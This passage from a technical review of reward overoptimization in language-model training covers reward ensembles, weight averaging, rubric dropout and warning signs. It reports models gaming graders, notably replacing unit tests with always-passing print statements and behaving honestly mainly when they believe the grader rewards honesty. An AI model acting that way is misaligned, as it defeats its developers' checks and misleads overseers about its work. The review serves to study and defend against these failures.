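| 0.01 | not run | not run | not run | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

With a strong penalty, the three kinds of reward were almost equally good. As the penalty weakened, the small single model collapsed first, followed by the ensemble with shared pretraining. The ensemble with different pretraining held up best, but its gold reward also fell, from 1.75 to 1.22. With 3-billion-parameter models, both ensembles were still improving at the weakest penalty tested.

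These gold rewards may be too high, because the larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen this data, showed more overoptimization in the PPO runs.

The policies also learned tricks that every ensemble member rewarded. In the assistant task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. The policies trained for factual consistency learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make factual errors. The models in an ensemble tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad answers in their training data, but a policy can produce answers far from that data,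 where all the models may extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

The type of label error probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Randomly reversed labels have no pattern, so they mostly cause different errors in each reward model, and an ensemble can reduce such errors. But human mistakes can teach every reward model the same pattern, such as a preference for longer responses. The noise may also explain why cautious rules did better in the study by Coste and colleagues. Eisenstein and colleagues found a slight advantage for such rules only with their smaller summary models, where they suspect variance is a bigger problem.

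Using models from different developers doesn't guarantee enough variety either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school maths problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the average log-probability of "Yes" when four language models evaluated each solution. The evaluators were the policy itself and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Combining them gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator did, and accuracy improved at first. With extended training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment used only the mean, so the minimum or a variance penalty might have done better. But it is hard to attribute the result to labels or pretraining seeds, and accuracy was measured against correct answers rather than another model's scores.

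### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of k models costs k times as much to run as one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, reduce this to the cost of a single model by averaging the reward models' weights:

w = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)/k

Averaging the models' weights works because the models all derive from the same pretrained network and remain close enough that weights between theirs also give good models. Averaging the weights of unrelated neural networks would normally give a useless model. The reward models differ because they are trained with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates, and start from different checkpoints of an earlier fine-tuning run.

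In a simplified two-layer network, averaging reward models' weights suppresses rare errors more than averaging their scores. Suppose each training run learns to use a certain feature with probability p. Averaging scores scales the feature's influence by p, while averaging weights scales it by p², because the feature is reduced by a factor of p in each layer. A quirk learned by one run in five therefore keeps 20% of its influence when scores are averaged but only 4% when weights are averaged. Neither method reduces a bias that every run learns.

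In an experiment with 25% of the training labels reversed, weight averaging reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did. It was also slightly more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar policies, with both methods close to 71% in the example shown.

The benefit was clearer in reinforcement learning. In 79.4% of comparisons, a policy trained for 3,500 steps on an average of six reward models beat one trained for 3,000 steps on the best single model. The gold reward still collapsed eventually. Averaging ten models delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate. Averaging two models' weights also worked better than averaging their scores, but the researchers didn't run larger ensembles because of the resources required.

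Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from the 79.4% figure. The judge was the same PaLM model that had labelled the training comparisons, so it could count its own labelling errors as quality. All the reward models also shared their pretraining, as the method requires, which rules out the variation in pretraining that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every model relies on summary length, the average probably will too. Merging the models also removes the disagreement signal that a variance penalty needs.

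### Randomly omitting rubric criteria

A rubric already contains many small rewards, so a developer can vary the reward without training or running another scorer. *Rubric Dropout* tests this on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on medical and science prompts. The training rubrics average almost 30 criteria, and many are generic requirements, such as clear organisation, that recur across prompts. A policy that finds an easy way to meet one of these is rewarded for it on almost every prompt.

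In the unmodified runs, the rubric stayed fixed. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run, proxy and gold scores on the HealthBench-Hard evaluation prompts rose together until about step 240. The gold score then declined from its peak of 31.2%, while the proxy score climbed to 72%, and the gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score on the ResearchQA benchmark fell 21.5 points from a peak of 67.5%, and late in training every answer ran to the length limit.

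Rubric dropout removes a random fraction f of the criteria at each training step, always leaving at least three. The reward is the weighted share met among those that remain:

reward = Σ mⱼwⱼsⱼ / Σ mⱼwⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, sⱼ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met, and mⱼ is 1 if the criterion is kept. All answers to a prompt share the same selection of criteria, because otherwise some would score higher simply by drawing easier ones. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the full score can still be logged.

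On average, dropout doesn't change which answers GRPO favours, apart from effects of its rescaling. It makes some advantages noisier than others. Suppose one answer leads its group by 5 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both leads average 2.5 points. The first lead is all or nothing and disappears half the time. The second disappears only once in 32 steps. In general, the variance of a lead is

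f(1 − f) · Σ (lead on criterion j, in points)²

which is 6.25 for the first answer and 1.25 for the second. This noise should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy one criterion more than it slows broad improvement. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The next table gives average gold scores over steps 400 to 600, with the best score from any step in brackets:

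| Evaluation and policy size | Full rubric | 30% omitted | 50% omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 28.2% (31.2%) | 29.2% (30.9%) | 30.1% (31.5%) |
| Medical, 4B | 23.2% (27.9%) | 23.9% (28.0%) | 26.2% (28.8%) |
| Medical, 1.7B | 16.3% (19.8%) | 18.0% (20.1%) | 16.3% (19.8%) |
| Science, 8B | 50.4% (67.5%) | 56.8% (69.4%) | 57.4% (69.8%) |
| Science, 4B | 41.6% (63.2%) | 47.0% (62.6%) | 43.7% (63.4%) |
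| Science, 1.7B | 34.4% (50.3%) | 36.8% (53.6%) | 37.8% (52.3%) |

Dropout raised the late gold score in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 3 points on the medical prompts and 7 on the science prompts, and left it unchanged in the twelfth. The peak scores barely changed, so the benefit came from a slower decline. In the largest science runs, the gold score fell by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% omitted, and 16.4 with 50% omitted. When the researchers extended the 8-billion-parameter runs to two full passes through the data, the run with 50% omitted kept its advantage.

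Policies trained with and without dropout earned almost the same reward on the full training rubrics, so dropout wasn't just slowing training. At step 600 in the largest science runs, the training judge passed 89.5% of the evaluation criteria without dropout and 88.3% with 50% dropout. The gold judge passed 46.0% without dropout and 53.4% with it. The gains were largest on criteria that require substance, such as comparisons, where the pass rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9%.

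The medical results are less certain. The largest gain, 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter policy, comes from one of the two repeated runs mentioned earlier, and the other scored slightly below the run without dropout. For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, late gold scores were 28.7% at a 20% dropout rate, 29.2% at 30%, 28.5% at 40%, 30.1% at 50% and 27.7% at 60%. All of these are within 2 points of the 28.2% for the full rubric, so the test doesn't show which rate is best. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are more convincing because they are about twice as large as the difference between the repeated runs, though each of those science settings had only one run.

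A variant called block dropout handles criteria that repeat the same requirement. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. It raised late gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain is again for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and averaging the two runs of each method reduces it to less than 1 point.

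The opposite approach is to give more weight to criteria on which a group's answers differ. A version of one such method, POW3R, averaged 27.0% late in the 8-billion-parameter medical run, slightly worse than the 28.2% from leaving the rubric alone. The difference could easily be noise, but the result gives no reason to prefer reweighting as a defence against exploitation.

Dropout also doesn't replace stopping at the right time. In the largest science runs, the best checkpoint without dropout scored 67.5%, about 10 points above the average late in training with 50% of criteria omitted. Some of that lead is luck, but 10 points is too much for luck alone to explain. Dropout mainly protects developers who train past the peak without noticing.

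### What each method costs and which errors it can reduce

| Method | Extra training | Scoring cost | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, same pretraining | k − 1 more reward models | k times | Quirks of one fine-tuning run | Biases from the labels or the pretrained model |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | The same, plus several pretrained models | k times | Quirks of one fine-tuning run or one pretrained model | Biases from the labels, and shortcuts that all the models reward |
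| Weight averaging | k − 1 more reward models | Unchanged | Quirks of one fine-tuning run, including memorised wrong labels | Biases from the labels or the pretrained model |
| Rubric dropout | None | Unchanged | Tricks that satisfy a few criteria | Tricks that satisfy most criteria, and anything the rubric omits |

Adding a variance penalty to an ensemble takes almost no extra compute, but the penalty can reduce only errors on which the models disagree. It can also discourage good answers of an unfamiliar kind, since the reward models may disagree about those too.

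Some ensembles need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs in which the reward models share one network and differ only in their output layers or in small sets of added weights called LoRA adapters. The paper cites an earlier comparison that found the adapters more effective against exploitation. In both designs, the reward models necessarily share the same pretraining.

With AI judges, scoring is the main cost. A 600-step run with 64 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt needs 614,400 grades. With the grade length assumed earlier, GPT-4o-mini would cost about $650 at the prices listed in *Rubric Dropout*, and a panel of five similarly priced judges would cost about $3,200. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for every grade would cost about $14,700. Dropout would still cost about $650, so it makes sense to try it before paying for a panel.

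One larger reward model may be a better use of the same scoring compute than an ensemble of small ones. In the Reddit summary task, five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining won 85.0% of best-of-64 comparisons, and one 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3%. Five 220-million-parameter models won 72.1%, while a single 770-million-parameter model won 79.2%. The ensemble did better in some other cases, including PPO on the same task, where five 770-million-parameter models reached a gold reward of 2.04 at the weakest penalty and one 3-billion-parameter model reached 1.73. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles and larger reward models each helped separately, so a developer with enough compute can combine them. Where a larger pretrained model already exists, a short pilot run can compare it with an ensemble that uses the same compute.

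## Whether exploitation grows as training continues

None of the ensembles, averaging methods or rubric changes in the previous section removed every error from the reward, so longer training gives the policy more time to exploit the errors that remain. Exploitation can grow in three senses: the proxy–gold gap can widen, a larger share of each new gain in reward can come from errors, or the policy can switch to new methods of exploitation. These changes need not happen together. If 40% of every new point of reward comes from errors, the gap is 4 points after a 10-point gain and 12 points after a 30-point gain, even though the share stays the same and the policy finds no new methods.

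### The gap between proxy and gold reward

The gap widened in most of the long runs described so far. Bai and colleagues saw this with two halves of one dataset, Gao and colleagues saw it with simulated labels, and it also happened in the largest medical run without rubric dropout.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. The proxy reward rose sharply in both medicine and science, while the score from their panel of three frontier models rose much less and then levelled off. If GPT-4o-mini's error rates had stayed fixed, its scores would have levelled off too, so it must have made more errors in the policy's favour as training went on. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close throughout.

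A flaw in the scorer doesn't guarantee that exploitation will grow much. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to make coding models exploit an insecure verifier. The researchers measured exploitation by the gap between that verifier's scores and those of a secure one. They tried many versions of reinforcement learning, but the models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward.

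### How much of each new gain comes from errors

Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much of the reward that a policy has just learned to earn is wrong. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts per field and calculated

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

The sums run over all criteria for all prompts, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel judges reject the criterion. If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 40 points, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 16 of those points, the exploitation rate is 40%.

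| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate climbed and then stayed high, but it was already substantial at the beginning. In science, nearly two thirds of the new credit in the first measured interval was wrong, so there was no early period free of exploitation.

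The researchers ran each setting only once because of limited compute, but they repeated the medical experiment with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies instead of the original 7-billion-parameter one. With both, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the medical result is unlikely to be a fluke.

The exploitation rate can rise because the policy earns more wrong credit or because it makes fewer real improvements. Suppose a policy gains 5 points of wrong credit in every interval. If it also gains 8 points of deserved credit early in training, the rate is 5/13, or 38%. If deserved gains later fall to 3 points, the rate rises to 5/8, or 63%, even though wrong credit is growing no faster. These numbers are invented, but the rise they produce is close to the one measured in medicine.

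The rate also counts a criterion again each time it loses and regains credit, so the rate could be high while the total amount of wrong credit stays constant. In the weak-judge runs, the widening gap shows that wrong credit did accumulate. It doesn't show how much of the rise in the rate came from faster exploitation and how much from slower learning.

The exploitation rate held steady under the strong judge, but this measure can miss declines in quality because the panel grades with the same rubric. Over training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for criteria that reward including something, but fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for criteria that reward avoiding something. Answers also made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

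When the judges saw no rubric, they rated the trained policy below its starting point in all four runs. On a 7-point scale, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The stronger judge limited the damage from both kinds of error, but the exploitation rate measures only the judge's own errors.

### When exploitation starts and how fast it spreads

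An ordinary AI judge has many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell when a policy began to exploit any one of them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem with CHERRL, a testbed that adds one known bias to a judge:

proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

The clean score comes from the ordinary judge and serves as the gold reward. A second judge sets b to 1 if it detects a particular feature in the answer and to 0 otherwise. The four features tested were certain words, a certain output format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, which gave eight combinations of feature and task.

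They define onset as the point when the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards has passed one threshold and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature has passed another. They applied 12 pairs of thresholds to smoothed data and took the most common result as the onset. The brackets in the table give the earliest and latest results.

| Task and rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
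|---|---|---|
| Health, blessings | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Health, certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The other two combinations, blessings with instructions and format with health questions, showed no exploitation. The researchers suspect these features were too rare for the policy to discover in the time available.

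The odds ratio measures whether a feature accompanies successful answers during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. It is the odds that a successful answer contains the feature, divided by the same odds for an unsuccessful answer. If 20% of successful answers and 10% of unsuccessful ones contain it, the ratio is (0.20/0.80)/(0.10/0.90) = 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

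Features with lower odds ratios were generally exploited later, probably because early training makes successful answers more common, along with whatever features they contain. But the highest ratio is only 1.09, so the experiment mainly shows that exploitation is slower when a feature tends to accompany bad answers. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common the feature was at the start, which could explain some of the differences in timing. The relationship held when the researchers changed the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0.

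Exploitation usually spread fast once it began. In five of the six runs, the frequency of the feature increased by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, regardless of the size of the bonus. Even when a prompt asked for the format directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A policy can find a flaw early but exploit it slowly because the required answer is hard to write.

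Exploitation that began later in training sometimes did more harm. The policy trained on health questions without an added bias scored 47.4 on HealthBench, up from 42.8 before training. The score was 43.2 with the bias for blessings, which had the earliest onset, and 36.1 with the bias for self-praise, which began almost 400 steps later. Self-praise also caused the largest loss on the instruction-following benchmark, with a score of 23.7 compared with 33.3 after training without a bias. If the health run had stopped at step 400, it would have shown no sign of self-praise, its most damaging flaw.

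These onset figures depend on how onset is defined as well as on the run. *SimHack* (2026), a study of forecasting, defines onset as the first step at which at least half of sampled answers show exploitation. By that definition, the slow-growing format bias would start much later than step 301. *SimHack* also reports that onset varies between repeated runs with identical settings, so a single pilot run cannot establish how many steps are safe.

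### Why steady pressure can look like a sudden change

A feature can spread suddenly even if the pressure behind it never changes. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If s measures how much of a trait an answer has, and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before, then

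change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

The average rises when updates favour answers that have the trait, whether or not the trait itself earned the reward. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change in p = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where p is the share of answers with the trait, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average values of ω for answers with and without it. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the trait is rare and largest when half of the answers have it.

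Suppose 0.1% of answers have a trait at the start, and each update multiplies the odds of having it by 1.05. The trait reaches 1% of answers after about 47 steps, 10% after 97, 50% after 142, and 90% after 187. A developer who checked 300 answers would probably find none with the trait at the start and about three at step 47. Over the next 140 steps, the trait would spread to 90% of answers, even though the reward, the training settings and the strength of the pressure stayed the same.

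The pressure in real training is less regular. GRPO compares answers within a group, so it can't directly favour a rare trait until at least one answer in a group has it. If 0.1% of answers have the trait and each group contains eight answers, fewer than 1% of groups will include it. Luck in these early samples may be one reason why the trait's onset varies between runs with the same setup.

Soubki and colleagues tested their formula by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt suggested an answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers then measured how much a wrong suggestion could shift the model towards the suggested answer. They also used the Price equation to calculate this change from the same answers before and after each update, and the result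 closely matched the change they measured separately over 100 updates.

With the formula, developers can use two neighbouring checkpoints to measure the pressure on a suspected trait. They sample answers from the earlier checkpoint, score each one for the trait, and calculate how much more or less probable each answer is under the later checkpoint. A positive covariance between the score and the change in probability shows that the update favoured the trait. The estimate is noisy for very rare traits, because few sampled answers will contain them.

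Trait selection decomposition, a separate framework that Apollo Research published in December 2026, also measures the training pressures on a trait. It was co-authored with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and was tested on several training pipelines. Developers need to know which pressure is responsible because a change in the trait's average doesn't show what to fix. If an unwanted phrase spreads because the judge rewards it, the developer needs to correct the judge, but that correction won't remove the pressure if the phrase merely appears in answers that are good for other reasons.

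### Whether the methods change

A policy may collect more of the same errors or find a new way to exploit the scorer. Mahmoud and colleagues found more of the same. They gathered 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from their four main runs and asked GPT-5.4 to describe the cause of each error, then grouped the descriptions:

| Error by the training judge | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Accepted an answer that met only part of the criterion | 36.0% |
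| Treated something missing or implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% |
| Accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim | 29.4% |

These shares barely changed during training and were nearly identical for the two judges, although GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many errors. This doesn't rule out a change in the policy's tactics, because the categories describe only what the judge got wrong. A policy that moved from vague prose to long lists of topics could still cause the same category of error.

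Coding experiments provide clearer examples of change. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems and let them tamper with the tests. For about the first 10 steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests but failed to earn reward that way. They then mostly solved the problems honestly until about step 25. After that, they learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed, and they mostly used this method for the rest of training. The same three phases appeared in both models, with five random seeds each. A developer who checked at step 20 could easily have concluded that the problem had gone away.

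Exploitation can also take a new form on a new task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured exploitation on the HumanEval programming benchmark in models at successive stages of training. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 4% in the original model to 41% after fine-tuning on synthetic examples and then reinforcement learning. Models had overridden the program that checked their answers in the training environment, but on HumanEval they wrote code that returned the expected outputs for the visible tests.

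The extent of such transfer varies. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned many ways to exploit coding tasks but showed only limited exploitation outside coding and almost no other harmful behaviour. The paper suggests that training taught the models a set of tactics and a weak tendency to use them, rather than a general disposition to cheat.

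Before these language-model experiments, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that exploitation can change abruptly. They trained agents in simulated environments, including road traffic and a video game, and more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In one traffic task, the proxy was the cars' average speed, while the real goal was a short average journey time. Small policies let a car merge onto the motorway, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road to keep the other cars moving quickly. Some of these changes happened suddenly as policy size increased, and the true reward dropped sharply.

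The traffic result concerns more capable policies, not simply longer training. But training can also make a policy more capable. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges and found a similar jump within a single run, after at least 700 steps.

The difference between the rubric and coding results probably comes from the kinds of errors the policy can exploit. A weak rubric judge makes thousands of small mistakes, so a policy can keep gaining reward from partly satisfied criteria. A unit test gives less partial credit for an imperfect exploit, but once the policy finds one that works, it can earn full reward with that exploit alone.

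### How exploitation carries over to later models

Developers usually train new models using tools, data and model outputs from earlier ones, so a flaw introduced in one run can grow across releases. OpenAI's problem with goblins shows how this can happen. As described earlier, the reward for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality favoured answers containing creature words such as "goblin", and during training the model also came to use these words more often without the Nerdy prompt.

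At first, the habit remained concentrated in the Nerdy personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". Nerdy used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Some of this difference came from the personality's prompt, which asked for playful language, rather than from the reward.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further. The reward made creature words more common in the policy's answers, and some of those answers became fine-tuning data. Training on that data made the model more likely to use the words, even when no reward favoured them. OpenAI found many examples containing creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal habits, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

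OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from reused data and how much from transfer during reinforcement learning.

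This case shows a weakness in comparing each checkpoint with the policy at the start of its run. If the starting policy has already inherited a habit, its KL distance is still zero and its gold score becomes the baseline. Only comparison with an earlier model, or an absolute measure of the habit, will show the full change. Using the same prompts and judges for each model would also help.

Other evidence links reinforcement learning with more exploitation in larger systems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared related models on identical tasks with tools and found substantially higher exploitation rates after reinforcement learning. The models included DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with this method. Such comparisons cover only finished models, so they can't show when exploitation rose or whether it would have continued to grow.

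### Whether models learn to follow the grader

Instead of learning only a set of flaws, a capable model might form a more general belief about what its grader rewards and act on it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define this behaviour as reward-seeking. It differs from exploitation because a reward-seeking model may behave well if the grader rewards good work. A model can also exploit tests through a simple habit, such as skipping difficult ones, without any belief about a grader.

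Reward-seeking is hard to measure when the grader and the user want the same thing. The researchers therefore made them disagree. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented articles and papers implying that the grader prefers a certain coding style and the user prefers the opposite. A second copy trained on documents with the two preferences reversed. Their measure is

grader gap = rate(grader wants it, user doesn't) − rate(user wants it, grader doesn't)

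where each rate is the frequency with which a copy uses the style. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. The researchers repeated the test with other authorities in the user's place, including the model's developer.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied its method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model. The grader gap rose during training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small and changed less, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to instructions in general. The paper limits this finding to some coding and alignment tasks.

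One task made a model choose between finishing its work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. Apollo Research reports how often two checkpoints broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The model could therefore have scored better on an ordinary honesty test that it recognised as a test, even as its behaviour came to depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

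As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. For gpt-oss-120b, this training increased the average grader gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed far less for Kimi K2.5, which had learned the behaviour less strongly. Training a model to exploit rewards can therefore increase reward-seeking, but the o3 result alone doesn't prove that exploitation increased during that run.

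In CHERRL, a policy has to produce a feature the grader favours before training can reinforce it. A reward-seeking model that already has an accurate belief about the grader could produce the feature deliberately the first time it sees a task. How much it exploits the grader might then depend less on how long it has trained on that task and more on what it has learned elsewhere.

### What applies to human feedback at a leading laboratory

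None of these studies tracked the proxy–gold gap through a long human-feedback run on a current frontier model. The closest experiment is still the 2022 split-data test by Bai and colleagues. It supports the expectation that the gap will widen, but its policies and reward models are now old.

The rubric experiments are newer, but their policies have 4 to 32 billion parameters. A leading laboratory can use a better scorer than GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria before training. The steady exploitation rate with GPT-OSS-120B, whose corresponding error rates were about 5%, may therefore be more relevant, although a laboratory's policy is also much more capable and the experiments don't show what happens when policy and judge are equally strong. Testing that would be difficult because it would require an independent panel clearly better than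 both.

CHERRL is better evidence of how exploitation develops than of how likely it is. The added bonus is 0.5, the same as the clean score an answer must exceed to count as successful in the analysis. Natural biases may be weaker, and they come in combinations that the experiment did not test. Human-feedback reward models also tend to favour features that are already common in good answers, such as length. The CHERRL results suggest that a policy would start exploiting these features early. This is consistent with the runs by Singhal and colleagues, in which length grew substantially within 200 steps.

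The o3 study and OpenAI's creature-word investigation both tracked a change during the training of frontier models, but the o3 run trained capabilities and included no safety training. A human-feedback reward may give a model less precise information about its grader than a coding test does. But human-feedback training often follows capabilities training, so a model may begin it already inclined to look for what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic, where a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

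The spread of creature words such as "goblin" in OpenAI's released product is direct evidence of a learned reward causing a growing fault. Users and employees noticed the fault before any training metric showed it, and "goblin" was easy to count once they knew to look. Overconfidence or subtle flattery could spread in the same way, but searching for a particular word would not find it.

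## Warning signs in training statistics and model internals

A developer who doesn't know which fault to look for can watch for general signs that a policy has begun to exploit its reward. Training software logs several statistics at every step with almost no extra computation, and researchers have proposed others that use the internal activations of the reward model or the policy. A good warning sign takes little computation, changes before the gold reward peaks and rarely gives false alarms. Few of the proposed signals have passed tests of all three.

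### Reward, length and other standard logs

The proxy reward can't show when exploitation begins. With both on the same scale,

change in proxy reward = change in quality + change in unearned credit

and the log records only the total. A policy that gains 4 points of quality and 1 point of unearned credit produces the same curve as one that gains 1 and 4. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the proxy reward peaked at the final checkpoint or within one evaluation interval of it. Yet in the two runs with the weak judge, the panel's score had peaked around the middle of training.

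A sudden jump in reward is still worth investigating, because some exploits spread quickly. In the CHERRL testbed, the judge's added bias is worth 0.5 points, so spreading the favoured feature to another 40% of answers adds 0.2 to the average reward. But real learning can also cause a jump, and a slow exploit may not cause one.

Answer length often changes early, but it also grows in healthier runs. With the weak judge, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length in medicine and 2.4 times in science. With the stronger judge, the exploitation rate didn't rise, but answers still grew to 2.8 and 1.6 times their original length. An alarm set at double the original length would have gone off in three of the four runs, including the medicine run with the stronger judge.

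Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. An entropy of 1.5 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 4.5 equally likely tokens, and 0.5 nats to about 1.6. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy by concentrating probability on high-scoring answers, whether or not those scores are correct. A narrow exploit can barely change average entropy. If every 750-token story began with the same 15-token line, average entropy would fall by only about 2%. No one appears to have tested whether entropy changes before the gold reward peaks.

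Repetition is easier to interpret. A common measure, distinct-2, divides the number of different two-word sequences in an answer by the total number. "The cat sat the cat sat" contains five such sequences, three of them different, so it scores 0.6. A sharp fall in the score usually means something is badly wrong, but it tends to come late, as the repeated headers did in the *Rubric Dropout* runs. Measuring repetition within each answer misses an opening line that the policy uses for every prompt, so developers also need to compare answers to different prompts.

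The spread of rewards within a group of answers tends to shrink late in training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, report that reward models then often give all the answers in a group nearly identical scores, because the answers have become more alike. GRPO gives even these tiny differences full weight. A developer can reword an answer without changing its meaning and compare the change in score with the spread. If rewording changes the score by 0.3 and the spread is only 0.2, the policy is probably learning mostly from noise.

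Neither a wider nor a narrower spread of rewards reliably indicates exploitation. If a fraction p of answers contain a feature that adds b to the reward, the feature alone contributes a standard deviation of b√(p(1 − p)). With b = 0.5, this is 0.05 when 1% of answers have the feature, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.05 again at 99%. As an exploit becomes more common, the spread therefore widens until half the answers use it, then narrows.

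### Why KL distance can stay small

KL distance measures how far the policy has moved, not whether it has moved towards better answers. A small change can be enough to exploit a scorer if it adds exactly the feature that the scorer overrates. To raise the share of answers with a feature from p to q while changing nothing else, the policy has to move by

KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

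| Share of answers with the feature at the start | KL distance needed to reach 90% (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 5.9 |
| One in a million | 12.1 |

Even the one-in-a-million feature requires less KL divergence than the 14 to 18 nats of Stiennon and colleagues' final summarisation policies, whose summaries people liked. If the feature added 0.5 points of reward, as in CHERRL, raising its frequency from 10% to 90% of answers would add an undeserved 0.4 points to the average reward. That change requires 1.8 nats, or less than 0.005 nats per token in a 400-token answer.

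Harmless changes of wording can also add a lot of KL distance, so exceeding a KL limit doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A KL limit doesn't guarantee safety either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes severe overoptimization as routine even under strict limits.

KL distance is more useful for comparing runs with the same training method, reward model and starting policy. If the gold reward peaked at 20 nats in a pilot run, a developer can measure it more often as a similar run approaches that distance. A sudden rise in KL distance is also a good reason to read some of the policy's answers, because it shows that the policy has changed quickly.

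### Disagreement among reward models

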